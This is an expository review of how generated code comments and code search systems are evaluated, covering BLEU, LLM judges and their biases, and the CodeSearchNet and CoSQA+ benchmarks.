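Readers may prefer a comment because it is longer, whether or not the extra words help. In the study by Yang and colleagues, ranking the ten sources of comments by average length gives almost the same order as the raters' ranking (Spearman's rho of 0.94). Raters may instead have preferred the longer comments because they contained more useful information, and the study can't separate the two explanations. *PARIKSHA* (2024) compared human and automated grading of chatbot answers in several languages, and also found a slight preference for longer answers,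 a little stronger in people than in models.

Some of the detail that impressed the Minas Gerais raters is of doubtful value. The long comment on the property descriptor ends by mentioning methods that every Java object has, for testing equality, computing a hash code and producing a text version of the object. Another comment graded 4+ in the 2026 study describes a whole class but refers near the end to "the method" without saying which one. It also gives advice about compatibility between two editions of a library, which a model could hardly work out from code alone. The model may have copied that advice from a programmer's comments inside the class.

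False details are a more serious problem. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, checked 540 generated comments on Java methods against the code, the original comments and any other methods the code called. About a fifth of GPT-4's comments contained a demonstrably false statement, as did a third of GPT-3's and half of StarCoder's. One comment said that a method throws an exception if a parameter isn't positive, but the code returns a "not a number" value.

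These figures are consistent with the Minas Gerais raters giving 2.7% of comments a grade of 1, because that grade was for comments that were entirely wrong. Kang and colleagues counted any comment with at least one false statement. They also chose methods with unusually long original comments, which may be harder to describe. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes.

Raters can easily miss a false statement in an otherwise good comment. The Minas Gerais raters looked at the code only when they thought it necessary. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment on assertions, programmers judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If raters are as poor at spotting errors in comments, the share of comments they call superior is too high.

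Using BLEU wouldn't correct their mistake. Kang and colleagues found no significant relationship between the accuracy of 141 GPT-3 comments and their BLEU or SentenceBERT scores. They had more success without the reference, by having a language model write tests based on each comment's claims and running those tests against the code. A higher share of tests passed for accurate comments than for comments that misdescribed the code's behaviour.

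A programmer's comment may also contain facts that aren't in the code. For a method that sets a compression format, the original comment listed the four formats that currently work. The model wrote, wrongly, that any format in the program's list would work, but nothing in the method or its class showed otherwise. The 2026 study includes a method called `setFixedInput`. According to the original comment, one setting makes the code faster but gives undefined results for unknown keys. GPT-3.5 wrote only that the method sets whether the input is fixed. The raters graded its comment 1, so here the difference from the reference did reflect a real fault.

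Evidence on whether models can keep comments short is weaker. Nazar and Treude (2026), in *Deterministic vs. Probabilistic Summarisation*, compared a language model with two rule-based programs on 150 Java files, using a second language model to rank the summaries. The language model's summaries came first for accuracy in 145 of 149 cases but first for conciseness in only 67. One of the rule-based programs came first for conciseness in 81, though its lead was not statistically significant. The conciseness rankings were also odd, since the judge most often ranked the shortest summaries last. Removing the word "concise" from the prompt slightly lowered the summaries' similarity to human ones.

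### Where BLEU and readers agree

BLEU and human preference sometimes agree. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* reports that automatic scores agreed strongly with human or model judgements in about 43% of the studies that collected such judgements, and weakly or inconsistently in the rest. It lists three studies in which people's ratings rose with BLEU. In one, Shin and colleagues had students and professionals steer GPT-4 through conversation, which raised its BLEU score by 8.3 points. In another, Zhou and colleagues trained a small network to use comments retrieved from similar code, and 12 experts preferred its output to that of older systems. The third, by Imani and colleagues, was about commit messages.

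Zhou's result is the easiest to explain. A network trained to imitate references seldom improves on them, so a better network usually comes closer to them. Steering GPT-4 by hand may have had a similar effect if people asked for the kind of comment that programmers usually write. However, the review also describes a study of commit messages in which evaluators judged a language model's message the best in 78% of cases, even when compared with the programmer's own, and BLEU scores matched the evaluators' preferences only weakly.

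The results of Yang and colleagues show both patterns. BLEU scores and human ratings gave the same ranking of their three trained networks, although the differences were small enough that this could be luck. Across all nine systems, Spearman's rho between BLEU and the average ratings was −0.87.

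## Language models as judges of comments

A large language model can grade a comment without a reference by reading it next to the code it describes. Given the `isEmpty` method and the comment "checks whether the collection has no elements", the model can recognize that `items.size() == 0` means the same thing, even though BLEU finds almost no matching words. Researchers call a model used this way an LLM judge. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues proposed the method for tasks such as question answering, and software researchers later adopted it for comments.

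### How a judge grades a comment

The judge's prompt contains the code, the comment, a list of criteria, a scale and sometimes the reference comment. A typical prompt, from *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), asks for a grade from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), with a reason, on each of three criteria. These are content adequacy (how much of the information in the code the comment covers), conciseness (whether the comment includes unnecessary information), and fluency and understandability (how easy the comment is to read).

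A judge can score each comment separately or compare several. *Context Matters* (Petrachini, de França and Araújo, 2026) uses comparison because earlier work had found it more stable. Its judge sees a Python function, the surrounding code and three comments, and ranks the comments without ties. But a ranking doesn't show whether the best comment is good, and the order in which the comments appear can affect the result. Crupi and colleagues had their judges score each comment separately, partly to avoid that problem.

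### Agreement with human raters

*Can Large Language Models Serve as Evaluators for Code Summarization?* (Wu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces CodeRPE, a judge that tells a model to act as a code reviewer, the code's original author, a code editor or a systems analyst. The model is given four graded examples, then grades a comment from 0 to 4 on coherence, consistency with the code, fluency and relevance, one criterion at a time. To test the judge, the researchers had 15 students use the same criteria to rate the 300 comments from the study by Shi and colleagues.

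When GPT-4 graded comments as a code reviewer, without a reference, Spearman's rho between its grades and the students' average ratings was 0.82, averaged over the four criteria. BERTScore and the best version of BLEU both had a rho of 0.64. Adding the reference or changing GPT-4's role made almost no difference. All four roles had a rho between 0.80 and 0.82.

These comments were unusually easy to grade because they came from five older networks that often wrote nonsense. For a method that marks a token as removed, one network produced "unmarks one create particular token data data data set for request". A judge can score well on these comments by separating readable ones from garbled ones, which is much easier than choosing between two competent comments.

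Crupi and colleagues set a harder test. They took 99 Java and 99 Python functions, chosen for their length, and collected the programmer's comment and comments from five language models for each. Nine people with master's degrees in computing rated the resulting 1,163 comments, three people to a comment. The same five models then acted as judges. (The researchers also tried three DeepSeek Coder models, which failed to produce grades for more than half of the comments.)

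The table shows how well each judge agreed with the median human rating for Java, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance. Unlike a rank correlation, it falls if a judge ranks the comments correctly but rates them all too highly.

| Judge | Content adequacy | Conciseness | Fluency and understandability |
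|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, 7 billion parameters | −0.04 | −0.64 | 0.04 |
| CodeLlama, 13 billion | −0.02 | −0.68 | 0.16 |
| CodeLlama, 34 billion | −0.11 | −0.40 | −0.02 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.18 | −0.23 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Agreement among the people | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Only GPT-4 Turbo agreed moderately well with people on content adequacy, and its alpha for Python was similar (0.63). The two smaller CodeLlama models gave nearly every comment a 4. The largest CodeLlama did no better than the smallest on content adequacy, so model size alone doesn't explain the results.

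The judges were better at ranking the sources of the comments. On average, people rated GPT-4 Turbo's comments highest for content adequacy (4.68), the programmers' fifth (2.97) and those of the smallest CodeLlama last (2.88). GPT-4 Turbo gave the same ranking but swapped the last two, and it showed no significant preference for its own comments. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked the six sources in the same order as GPT-4 Turbo, although its alpha for single comments was only 0.18. GPT-3.5 Turbo might therefore be able to pick the better of two summarisers, at least when they differ as much as these did.

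A third judge's grades agreed much less closely with people's. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWE-Judge, which averages several grades from GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model. The model can grade an output directly, reassess its first grade, compare the output with the reference, check for the reference's essential properties, or write tests and judge whether the output would pass them. SWE-Judge tries 57 combinations of these methods on ten human-rated examples and keeps the one whose grades agree best with the human ratings.

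Zhou and colleagues tested SWE-Judge on 1,611 comments that Roy and colleagues' participants had rated. SWE-Judge's scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.36 with the ratings of content adequacy, compared with 0.24 for SIDE, which compares a comment's embedding with the code's, and 0.14 for BLEU. But asking the model to "assign a correctness score" gave a tau of 0.31, and averaging all the methods gave 0.30. The extra methods therefore helped only when the ten rated examples were used to choose among them. Ten ratings are very few for choosing among 57 combinations, and another ten might well have favoured a different one.

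On comments, SWE-Judge's average kappa with individual raters was about 0.05, compared with 0.16 between the raters themselves. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it can't yet replace people for this task, although on generated code and bug fixes it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. The low agreement on comments is partly due to the ratings, since no judge can agree closely with raters who disagree this much among themselves. Crupi and colleagues had considered using the same data but rejected it because the raters agreed so little (an alpha of about 0.2 for content adequacy).

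### Prompt wording, repeated grading and calibration

Small changes to the prompt can change how well a judge agrees with people. When Crupi and colleagues included the human raters' detailed guidelines in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's alpha for Python comments fell from 0.63 to 0.55 for content adequacy and from 0.36 to 0.03 for conciseness. Asking it to reason step by step before grading Java comments raised its alpha for content adequacy from 0.58 to 0.60 but lowered its alpha for conciseness from 0.40 to 0.17.

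GPT-4 Turbo was usually the best judge under all four prompts, so the prompt's wording seldom affected which model to use, but it greatly affected how far to trust the grades. The figures in the table may also slightly overstate GPT-4 Turbo's performance, because Crupi and colleagues chose the prompt that worked best for it on the same comments.

Wu and colleagues also varied the prompt for an older model, text-davinci-003. When the prompt asked only for a score, the model's average rho with the students' ratings was 0.72. When it also asked for an explanation after the score, rho fell to 0.68. Averaging three separate gradings raised rho to 0.78, a larger gain than any change in format produced.

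Some researchers now routinely have the judge score each comment several times. Haque, Afrin and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Fine-Tuning in Code-Related Tasks*, had GPT-5 Mini score each comment five times with the prompt from Crupi and colleagues, and averaged the results. They also compared the judge's scores with human ratings of 200 code-comment pairs. This check was necessary because the prompt had been selected for GPT-4 Turbo and might not suit GPT-5 Mini.

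Calibration means comparing a judge's scores with human ratings of a sample of comments, and adjusting the judge if necessary. Researchers can use the sample to choose a prompt, as in SWE-Judge, or to estimate how far to trust the final scores. If they use the same ratings for both, the estimate will be too optimistic, because they picked the prompt that happened to fit those ratings. The sample must also resemble the comments under test. GPT-4's scores correlated highly with human ratings of comments from old neural networks, but this is weak evidence of how well it would grade comments from current language models.

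### Irrelevant cues and the order of the candidates

Averaging several gradings reduces random variation but doesn't correct a bias that affects every grading in the same way. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) looked for such biases using 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks, with one right and one wrong answer in each pair. The tasks were writing code, repairing code and writing tests, so the results may not carry over exactly to comments, but a judge comparing two comments makes the same kind of choice.

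The researchers showed each pair in both orders, then added notes to the prompt that described the two answers without changing either. One note said the first answer had a confident, constructive tone and the second was hesitant. Others said the first answer followed an expert handbook, was a refined revision, or was longer and more detailed. The table shows how these notes affected Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model, when it judged newly written code. The last column is calculated from the other two.

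| Note about the first answer | Accuracy when the right answer came first | Accuracy when it came second | Chose the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 44% | 58% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78% | 24% | 77% |
| Refined revision | 87% | 17% | 85% |
| Confident tone | 93% | 8% | 92% |
| Longer and more detailed | 30% | 72% | 29% |

Even without a note, the model favoured whichever answer came first. With the note about tone, it chose the first answer 92% of the time, almost regardless of which answer was right. Anyone who tested only pairs with the right answer first would have concluded that the note raised the model's accuracy from 61% to 93%.

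Even without a note, this model was close to guessing, with an accuracy of only about 53% over both orders, so it had little basis for preferring either answer. The same note affected Qwen3-4B less, which was right about 71% of the time. It raised the share of cases in which Qwen3-4B chose the first answer from about 46% to 55%. However, Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict in only about half of the code-writing cases, and these figures exclude the rest.

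Zhao and colleagues also report large effects for a GPT model, but these figures can't be relied on. In one case, adding a note that the first answer had rich formatting and engaging trivia reportedly lowered the model's accuracy at judging tests from 77% to 61%. On hard code-writing pairs, all 12 of the GPT model's published accuracies are exactly 20.35 percentage points higher than those of Qwen3-4B. Every other task and level of difficulty also has its own constant gap, except that no GPT figure exceeds 97.50. Separate tests of two models wouldn't produce such a pattern, so the audit is good evidence of bias in small judges but doesn't show how easily a stronger one can be swayed.

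The audit also shows why a consistent judge may not be a good one. When Qwen2.5-Coder-3B judged the same code-writing pairs twice without a note, it gave the same verdict 59% of the time. Adding the note about tone raised this to 86%, because the model followed the note in both runs.

Researchers can control for order by showing each pair in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie. Petrachini and colleagues instead assigned the labels A, B and C at random, once for each function and amount of surrounding code. Over thousands of functions, this should prevent the order from favouring one source of comments, but any single ranking may still depend on the order. They also used Claude to judge comments written by GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models, so that no model judged comments from its own family. Hiding which system wrote each comment would remove some of the cues that Zhao and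 colleagues tested, but the comment itself can still have a confident tone.

### Why agreement doesn't prove accuracy

A judge can agree closely with human raters and still miss every factual error. Suppose five comments out of 100 contain a false statement, and careful raters notice and rank those five last. A judge ranks the other 95 in the raters' order but doesn't notice the errors, so the five false comments are spread evenly through its list. Spearman's rho would still be about 0.90, higher than the 0.82 that Wu and colleagues measured for GPT-4.

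Human raters may miss errors too, as the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment often did. If the raters and the language model both score the same fluent but false comment highly, their shared mistake raises the measured agreement.

The criteria can also omit accuracy. In the prompt by Crupi and colleagues, none of the three criteria is directly about whether the comment is true. A comment can cover everything in the code, read well and contain one false detail. The judge may lower its grade for that detail, but a high grade doesn't show that it checked the comment for accuracy.

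Another experiment by Crupi and colleagues is a better test of whether a model can check facts. They gave the judges a description and a function and asked whether the function did what the description required, which is close to asking whether a comment is true of its code. GPT-4 Turbo accepted half of the Java functions that failed their tests and rejected 28% of those that passed.

Some of these mistakes have causes other than poor understanding of code. When the researchers examined a sample of wrong functions that the judges had accepted, they attributed 37% to faults the judges had missed. Most of the others involved vague descriptions or code the judge couldn't see. In a further test, GPT-4 Turbo caught at least 88% of the bugs the researchers had deliberately inserted into correct functions. But it rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python functions after harmless rewrites,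 although it had accepted the originals. Current models are much better at programming and would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

### Checking one claim at a time

Wu and colleagues give an example of a comment that a single grade describes poorly. A Java method called `poln` converts an object to a string, passes the string to `po`, and then calls `pln`. ChatGPT wrote that `poln` prints the string and a newline character. The judge gave this comment 4 out of 4 for consistency with the code, but its input didn't include the definitions of `po` and `pln`. Wu and colleagues call the statement about printing a hallucination. It may well be true, given the method names, but the code in the input doesn't establish it.

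Petrachini and colleagues try to prevent such mistakes by telling their judge to treat the function's body as the main evidence and to penalise claims that the code doesn't support. This instruction makes the judge's task clearer, but the judge still returns only a ranking and a short reason, so a reader can't see which claims it checked.

A more thorough method is to split the comment into separate claims and label each one supported, contradicted or impossible to tell. For `poln`, the code supports the claims that the method takes an object and converts it to a string, but the claims that it prints the string and adds a newline can't be decided without looking up `po` and `pln`. A person can check these verdicts much more easily than a score of 4 out of 4. Claims about behaviour can also become tests, as in the work by Kang and colleagues, so that the result comes from running the code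 instead of from a model's opinion.

The share of supported claims would still be a poor grade on its own because it ignores omissions. The comment "Returns a boolean" on `isEmpty` would get a perfect score, so a separate score has to measure how much of the method's behaviour the comment covers. A language model can also make mistakes when it splits the comment into claims or when it checks them.

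A programmer's comment can make a true claim that nothing in the code supports, such as a warning that an option is unsafe with certain data. A judge that penalises every unsupported claim will mark that comment down. In a ranking like the one by Petrachini and colleagues, where the original comment competes with two generated ones, this rule could favour the models, because their comments are based only on the code.

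## CodeSearchNet: a different winner when people judged the results

The usual test of code search also depends on comments that programmers happened to write, but it uses them as queries instead of answers. It comes from CodeSearchNet, which Husain and colleagues at GitHub and Microsoft Research released in 2019. Their most sophisticated search model did best on this test, but their simplest neural model did best when they used real queries and had people judge the results.

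### Finding a function from its own documentation

Husain and colleagues tried to make the documentation look more like search queries by keeping only its first paragraph and dropping anything shorter than three tokens. They also removed very short functions, constructors, functions with "test" in their names, and near-duplicate code.

In the MRR test, the model has to find each function among 999 distractors that nobody chose for their difficulty. *Bag-of-Words Baselines for Semantic Code Search* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2021) explains that the test set is cut into batches of 1,000 pairs, and the other functions in the batch are the distractors. For the query "returns true if the list is empty", most distractors will have nothing to do with lists, so the word "empty" in a function's name may be enough to find it.

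Some distractors are also right answers. Removing duplicate code doesn't remove duplicate documentation, and Zhang and colleagues show two Ruby functions, both called `putcat`, with identical documentation. If both are in the same batch, a model that ranks the "wrong" one first and the other second scores 0.5 instead of 1 for a good result. Their counts imply that about a quarter of the functions in CodeSearchNet share their documentation with at least one other function, usually in the same project. How often this affects the score depends on how often functions with the same documentation end up in the same batch.

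### Ninety-nine real queries

For the second test, Husain and colleagues collected common Bing queries that often led people to click on code and added some rewritten questions from StaQC, a data set based on Stack Overflow. They then removed queries that only named a particular function, which left 99.

Nobody could judge six million functions for each query, so the researchers combined the results of their own neural models and Elasticsearch, a widely used keyword search engine, and took the top ten for each query in each of the six programming languages. Volunteers graded these results in languages they knew well. They gave a 3 to code they would copy with minor changes or use as a library, a 2 to code they would use as a starting point, a 1 to code that contained some useful pointers, and a 0 to code they would never want to see for that query.

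Of the 4,026 grades, 2,089 are for Python and only 166 are for Go, fewer than two per query. Some pairs received several grades, so they cover at most 3,135 different pairs, about half of the 5,940 possible candidates.

Husain and colleagues scored the models with two versions of NDCG. One covers only the graded functions, and the other covers the whole collection, including millions of functions that nobody graded.

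### The reversal

All the neural models compare an embedding of the query with an embedding of each function. They are trained to match each function with its own documentation, which is almost exactly the task in the MRR test.

They differ in how they produce the embeddings. Neural bag of words learns an embedding for each word or sub-token and combines them without regard to order. Self-attention, the main mechanism in Transformers, adjusts each token's embedding according to the tokens around it. The other two are a convolutional network, which processes short runs of tokens, and a recurrent network, which processes the tokens in sequence.

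| Model | MRR, documentation as queries | NDCG, graded functions only | NDCG, whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | 0.701 | 0.493 | 0.240 |
| Convolutional network | 0.621 | 0.404 | 0.165 |
| Neural bag of words | 0.617 | 0.574 | 0.340 |
| Recurrent network | 0.426 | 0.145 | 0.046 |
| Self-attention for queries, bag of words for code | – | 0.566 | 0.333 |
| Elasticsearch | – | 0.337 | 0.205 |

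Self-attention clearly leads on MRR, but bag of words beats it on both versions of NDCG. Bag of words also has the higher NDCG in each of the six languages, though this is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because the same 99 queries were used for every language.

Self-attention's reported average MRR of 0.701 can't be an average of its scores in the six languages, because it is higher than all of them (the best is 0.692, for Python). Perhaps the researchers mixed the languages in each batch, which would have made many distractors easier to rule out. A plain average of the six scores is 0.563 for self-attention and 0.518 for bag of words, a smaller lead than in the reported averages. Bag of words was already ahead on MRR in JavaScript and Ruby, the languages with the least training data, so human judgments changed the winner only in the other four.

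### Shared vocabulary

Husain and colleagues attribute the result to the difference between documentation and queries. The person who documents a function has often just written it and tends to use the same words in the code and the documentation, while someone searching for the code hasn't seen it and may use other words. They also note that bag of words is good at matching keywords, which seems to matter a great deal in real searches.

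This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If documentation shares more words with the code than real queries do, a model that matches keywords well should do especially well on documentation, yet bag of words lost there. Self-attention may instead have learned patterns in documentation that don't carry over to searches. But the hybrid model in the table suggests that the queries' wording wasn't the main difficulty. It used self-attention to encode the queries and bag of words to encode the code, and its NDCG was almost as high as that of bag of words alone.

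Husain and colleagues also support their explanation by stating that Elasticsearch did best, but it ranks fifth of six in their table on the graded functions. They thank a reader for finding an indexing bug that had significantly affected their results, so the statement may predate the correction.

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence of how well keyword search works. They ran BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, on the documentation test. It beat self-attention in four of the six languages, including Ruby (0.579 against 0.365) and Go (0.729 against 0.681), and lost clearly only in Python. It needed no training beyond choosing a few settings. Splitting names such as `readFile` into separate words raised its score for Java from 0.400 to 0.602.

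The comparison slightly favours BM25, because Zhang and colleagues accepted any function with the same documentation as correct, while the self-attention scores they copied came from an evaluation that did not. This difference could explain BM25's narrow win in Java (0.602 against 0.587) but is unlikely to explain its win in Ruby. CodeBERT, a Transformer pretrained on large amounts of code and text, beat BM25 in all six languages.

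Newer models also rely heavily on names. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) took functions from CodeSearchNet and renamed their variables and other local identifiers without changing what the code does. One version used placeholders such as `var0`, and another used names from an unrelated function. The table gives the MRR with documentation as queries.

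| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Text-embedding-3 (OpenAI) | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

It makes sense for a model to use names, as programmers do, because a good name is often the quickest clue to what code does. But given the drop, a high MRR on well-named functions is weak evidence of how well a model will handle badly named ones. Even the scores with placeholders may overstate the models' ability, because calls to outside libraries kept their original names.

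### Four changes at once

Husain and colleagues changed the queries, the pool of candidates, the labels and the formula all at once, so the reversal alone doesn't show that MRR is a bad formula. The second test used real queries instead of documentation. Models ranked either a few graded functions or the whole collection, instead of batches of 1,000. Functions were graded from 0 to 3, whereas the first test had one right answer per query. Any of these changes could have helped bag of words.

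The formula is probably the least important of the four. When a query has a single right answer at rank r, its reciprocal rank is 1/r and its NDCG is 1/log₂(r + 1), so both depend only on r. *Beyond Retrieval* (Xue, Liao and colleagues, 2026) says that this makes the two scores perfectly correlated. They always put two results for the same query in the same order, but their averages over several queries can rank models differently. Suppose one model puts the right answers to two queries at ranks 1 and 20, and another puts both at rank 2. The first model has the higher MRR (0.525 against 0.500), but the second has the higher average NDCG (0.631 against 0.614).

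Such disagreements are likely only when models are close. *CLARC* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for a newer test on C and C++ code. On the simplest group of functions, BM25, CodeT5+, Nomic, OASIS and OpenAI's embedding model rank in the same order on both scores, even though OASIS leads Nomic by less than half a point out of 100.

Husain and colleagues don't report two results that would help separate the causes: each model's MRR on the 99 real queries, counting grades of 2 and 3 as correct, and each model's NDCG on the documentation queries. If bag of words also led on MRR for the real queries, that would rule out the formula as the cause, but we still couldn't separate the effects of the queries, candidates and labels.

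### What the annotators noticed

The volunteers' comments describe several problems that a test with one right answer can't capture. Some results did what the query asked but were hard to read, slow or insecure, and some volunteers marked them down because they wouldn't want to see such code. In the documentation test, a function is correct if the documentation was written for it, however bad the code is.

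Other queries were ambiguous. For "how to determine if a string is a valid word", the right function depends on what counts as valid in the program. Annotators also disagreed about functions that relied on helper functions elsewhere, which wouldn't work if copied alone. Whether a general function was better than a project-specific one depended on the purpose of the search, which the query didn't give. The instructions allowed for several purposes, from copying code to getting a rough idea of how something works, so two careful people could give the same function different grades.

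More than one person graded 891 of the pairs. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.47 when weighted to count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Small differences in NDCG therefore mean little, particularly in Go.

The clearest errors were functions that did the opposite of what the query asked, such as `stringToInt` for "convert int to string". The documentation test would penalise a model for ranking `stringToInt` above the right function only if `stringToInt` were among the 999 distractors, which will seldom happen because most distractors are unrelated to the query.

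Models did not have to solve this problem to do well in the human test either. Neural bag of words ignores word order, so it gives "convert int to string" and "convert string to int" the same embedding and returns the same results for both. It still came first, presumably because few of the 99 queries depended on word order or because it did well enough on the others to make up for those that did.

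### Good results that nobody graded

The candidates came from the researchers' own models, so the grades cover only the kinds of result those models could find. If a later model found an excellent function that none of them had ranked highly, the function would earn no credit under the whole-collection version of NDCG. It could also lower the later model's score by pushing graded functions down the list. Husain and colleagues warn about this and therefore report the other version too.

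Ranking only the graded functions avoids that penalty, but it leaves out the hard part of the search, which is picking a few plausible functions out of millions. The earlier models have already done that, so the new model only has to put their picks in order. It gets no credit for finding relevant functions the earlier models missed. A fairer comparison would have people grade the new model's top results as well, which costs money for every new model.

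The documentation test needs no such work. *Multimodal Representation for Neural Code Search* (Gu, Chen and Monperrus, 2021) says that competitors measured MRR themselves before submitting a model, and the competition then computed NDCG on the human grades. Gu and colleagues built their own model from self-attention encoders and highlight its gains in MRR. Self-attention was a reasonable choice by that score, although it had lost to bag of words on the human grades.

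### Documentation as queries in 2025 and 2026

GitHub's *Introducing the CodeSearchNet challenge* (2019) described the documentation pairs as "not directly related to code search" but suitable for training, and the public leaderboard used the human grades. Researchers still use the documentation pairs as a test. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025), the report on a family of embedding models, includes CodeSearchNet among its code benchmarks and scores it with NDCG, but changing the formula does not make the queries more realistic. *XSearch* (2026) tests models on familiar data with CodeSearchNet, scored by MRR, and then on CoSQA+, where a query can have several right answers.

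Researchers also build new tests this way, especially where no collection of real queries exists. *ArkTS-CodeSearch* (He, Ermakov and colleagues, 2026) collects 24,452 functions in ArkTS, the main language for apps on the OpenHarmony operating system, and uses their comments as queries. It runs each query against the whole test set instead of a batch of 1,000, which makes the search harder, but the query still comes from the programmer who wrote the function.

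Xue and colleagues call this approach "Docstring Retrieval, Not Code Search" (a docstring is documentation inside a function). They also object that CodeSearchNet has been public since 2019 and that developers have trained many code models on it, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. The problem also affects CoIR, a popular collection of search tests that draws most of its material from CodeSearchNet and its offshoots. Xue and colleagues still use CodeSearchNet to help train their own model, a use much closer to what GitHub intended.

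Wang and colleagues tried to remove the shared vocabulary by having language models describe C and C++ functions, with instructions not to mention any names from the code. On the simplest functions, BM25 had an MRR of 0.08, while the best embedding models scored above 0.86. BM25 scores 0.55 to 0.73 on CodeSearchNet. The programming languages and candidates differ too, but a drop this large suggests that shared words account for much of BM25's success with documentation. The new queries are not very realistic either, since those for the simplest functions average about 88 tokens and a model wrote them from the code being searched for.

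Real searches are often much shorter. Xue and colleagues tested eleven embedding models on programming problems, using model-written keyword queries that averaged 19 tokens. None had an NDCG above 0.015, although the best reached 0.58 with longer descriptions of the same problems. Scores that low are close to what a random ordering would get, so the short queries may not have contained enough information to identify the right problem, or the test may be faulty. These results are weak evidence that the models would fail on the short queries programmers write.

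Having experts write the queries doesn't fully solve the problem. Pantha, Kumbam and colleagues (2026) built two tests for scientific software in *Scientific Code Search at Scale*. One pairs about 118,000 pieces of code with queries made from their documentation or names. The other covers searches for whole software projects and uses 219 queries that scientists wrote, based on needs they or their colleagues had met in their research. But the scientists started from projects they already knew and wrote questions those projects would answer, so they may have borrowed some of the projects' vocabulary and could easily have missed suitable projects they had never heard of.

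## Search queries with several correct answers and plausible wrong ones

Suppose a programmer searches for "check if a list is empty", and the test's only labelled answer is the `isEmpty` method from the first section. A search engine ranks it fourth, below three snippets that do the same job in other ways but aren't labelled as correct. The programmer could use the first result, so the reciprocal rank should be 1, but it is scored as 0.25.

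Labelling every correct snippet would fix this error, but MRR would still count only the first correct result. A list with one correct snippet followed by nine useless ones would score the same as a list of ten correct snippets. The difference may not matter to someone who needs one working snippet, but it will matter to someone who wants to compare approaches or can't use the library that the first snippet needs.

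Missing labels can also make the worse of two engines score higher. Suppose a collection holds N equally good answers to a query, but only one is labelled. A perfect engine that puts all N at the top in random order has an expected reciprocal rank of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) ÷ N, which is 0.75 for two answers, 0.46 for five and 0.29 for ten. An engine that finds only the labelled answer and ranks it first, perhaps because it shares a rare word with the query, scores 1.

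In *CoSQA+*, Gong, Wu and colleagues (2024) criticise existing code search data sets for typically pairing each query with a single snippet, when a query might have more than one valid answer.

### One labelled answer per query

The queries in CoSQA+ come from an older data set, *CoSQA* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2021), which took 20,604 Python queries from Bing's search logs. For each query, a version of CodeBERT picked the most similar function from CodeSearchNet, and at least three people marked whether it answered the query (1) or not (0). Their agreement was moderate (an alpha of 0.63), even after the researchers removed the pairs that caused the most disagreement.

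The search test uses 500 of the queries whose function got a 1, and the model has to find that function among 6,267. The other 6,266 count as wrong, although nobody compared them with the query, and some could be correct. For "python measure distance between 2 points", the annotators' instructions accept both a function that computes the distance and one that computes its square, but a test with one right answer has to count one of them as a mistake.

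Xue and colleagues audited the ten data sets in CoIR, the collection of search tests mentioned in the previous section, and found that every query there also has exactly one right answer, a limitation that CoIR's developers acknowledge. They also argue that three of the ten don't test code search. In one, the model must match the two halves of a function cut at a random point, and both halves carry the function's name. In another, it must find the last reply in a conversation that already contains working code. The third has almost no code in it.

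When a query has only one right answer, recall (the share of the right answers that appear in the top ten, say) can only be hit or miss, but NDCG and MRR still depend on where that answer ranks. If it drops from first place to fifth, recall stays at 1 while the other two scores fall. Xue and colleagues write that all three measures become hit or miss, but their own appendix makes clear that this is true only of recall.

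### Letting tests decide which snippets are correct

CoSQA+ keeps the queries from CoSQA and allows each one several correct snippets. In the first version, Gong and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, to label five candidates for each query as correct or incorrect. In the current version, they label 20 candidates per query, 412,080 pairs in all, and run code to help decide which are correct.

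A program built around the language model DeepSeek-V3 screens each pair of query and code snippet, writes a test for what the query asks, runs the test on the snippet, repairs the test if it crashes, and then labels the pair. For "convert int to string", the test could pass in the number 5 and check that the function returns the text "5". A function that converts strings to ints would fail, even if its name closely matched the query.

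To check the labels, Gong and colleagues had three expert programmers write and run their own tests for 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, and treated the majority verdict as correct.

| Who labelled the pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with executed tests | 93.9% |
| Experts without tests | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 without tests | 88.3% |
| o1-mini without tests | 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet without tests | 86.3% |

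The experts also agreed more when they had tests, with an alpha of 0.82 compared with 0.60 for people who only read the code. Much of the disagreement in earlier labels may therefore have come from misreading the code rather than from interpreting the query differently.

The comparison somewhat favours the winner, because the experts who set the standard also used tests. Anyone writing a test for an ambiguous query has to choose one meaning, and two testers may choose the same one for no good reason. One query that caused trouble, "python fabric verbose logging", could be about logging in general or about a library called Fabric. A single accuracy figure also combines two kinds of error, rejecting correct snippets and accepting wrong ones, and only the first recreates the problem of unlabelled answers.

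The tests helped only when they ran properly. When Gong and colleagues removed the step that repairs broken tests, accuracy fell to 85.4%, lower than when DeepSeek-V3 just read the code. Asking the model to predict the test's result gave 85.3%. Even with repairs, about one test program in six didn't run. The method was also less accurate outside Python, at 80% to 85% on PHP, Java and Go, though it beat the model without tests by at least eight points in each.

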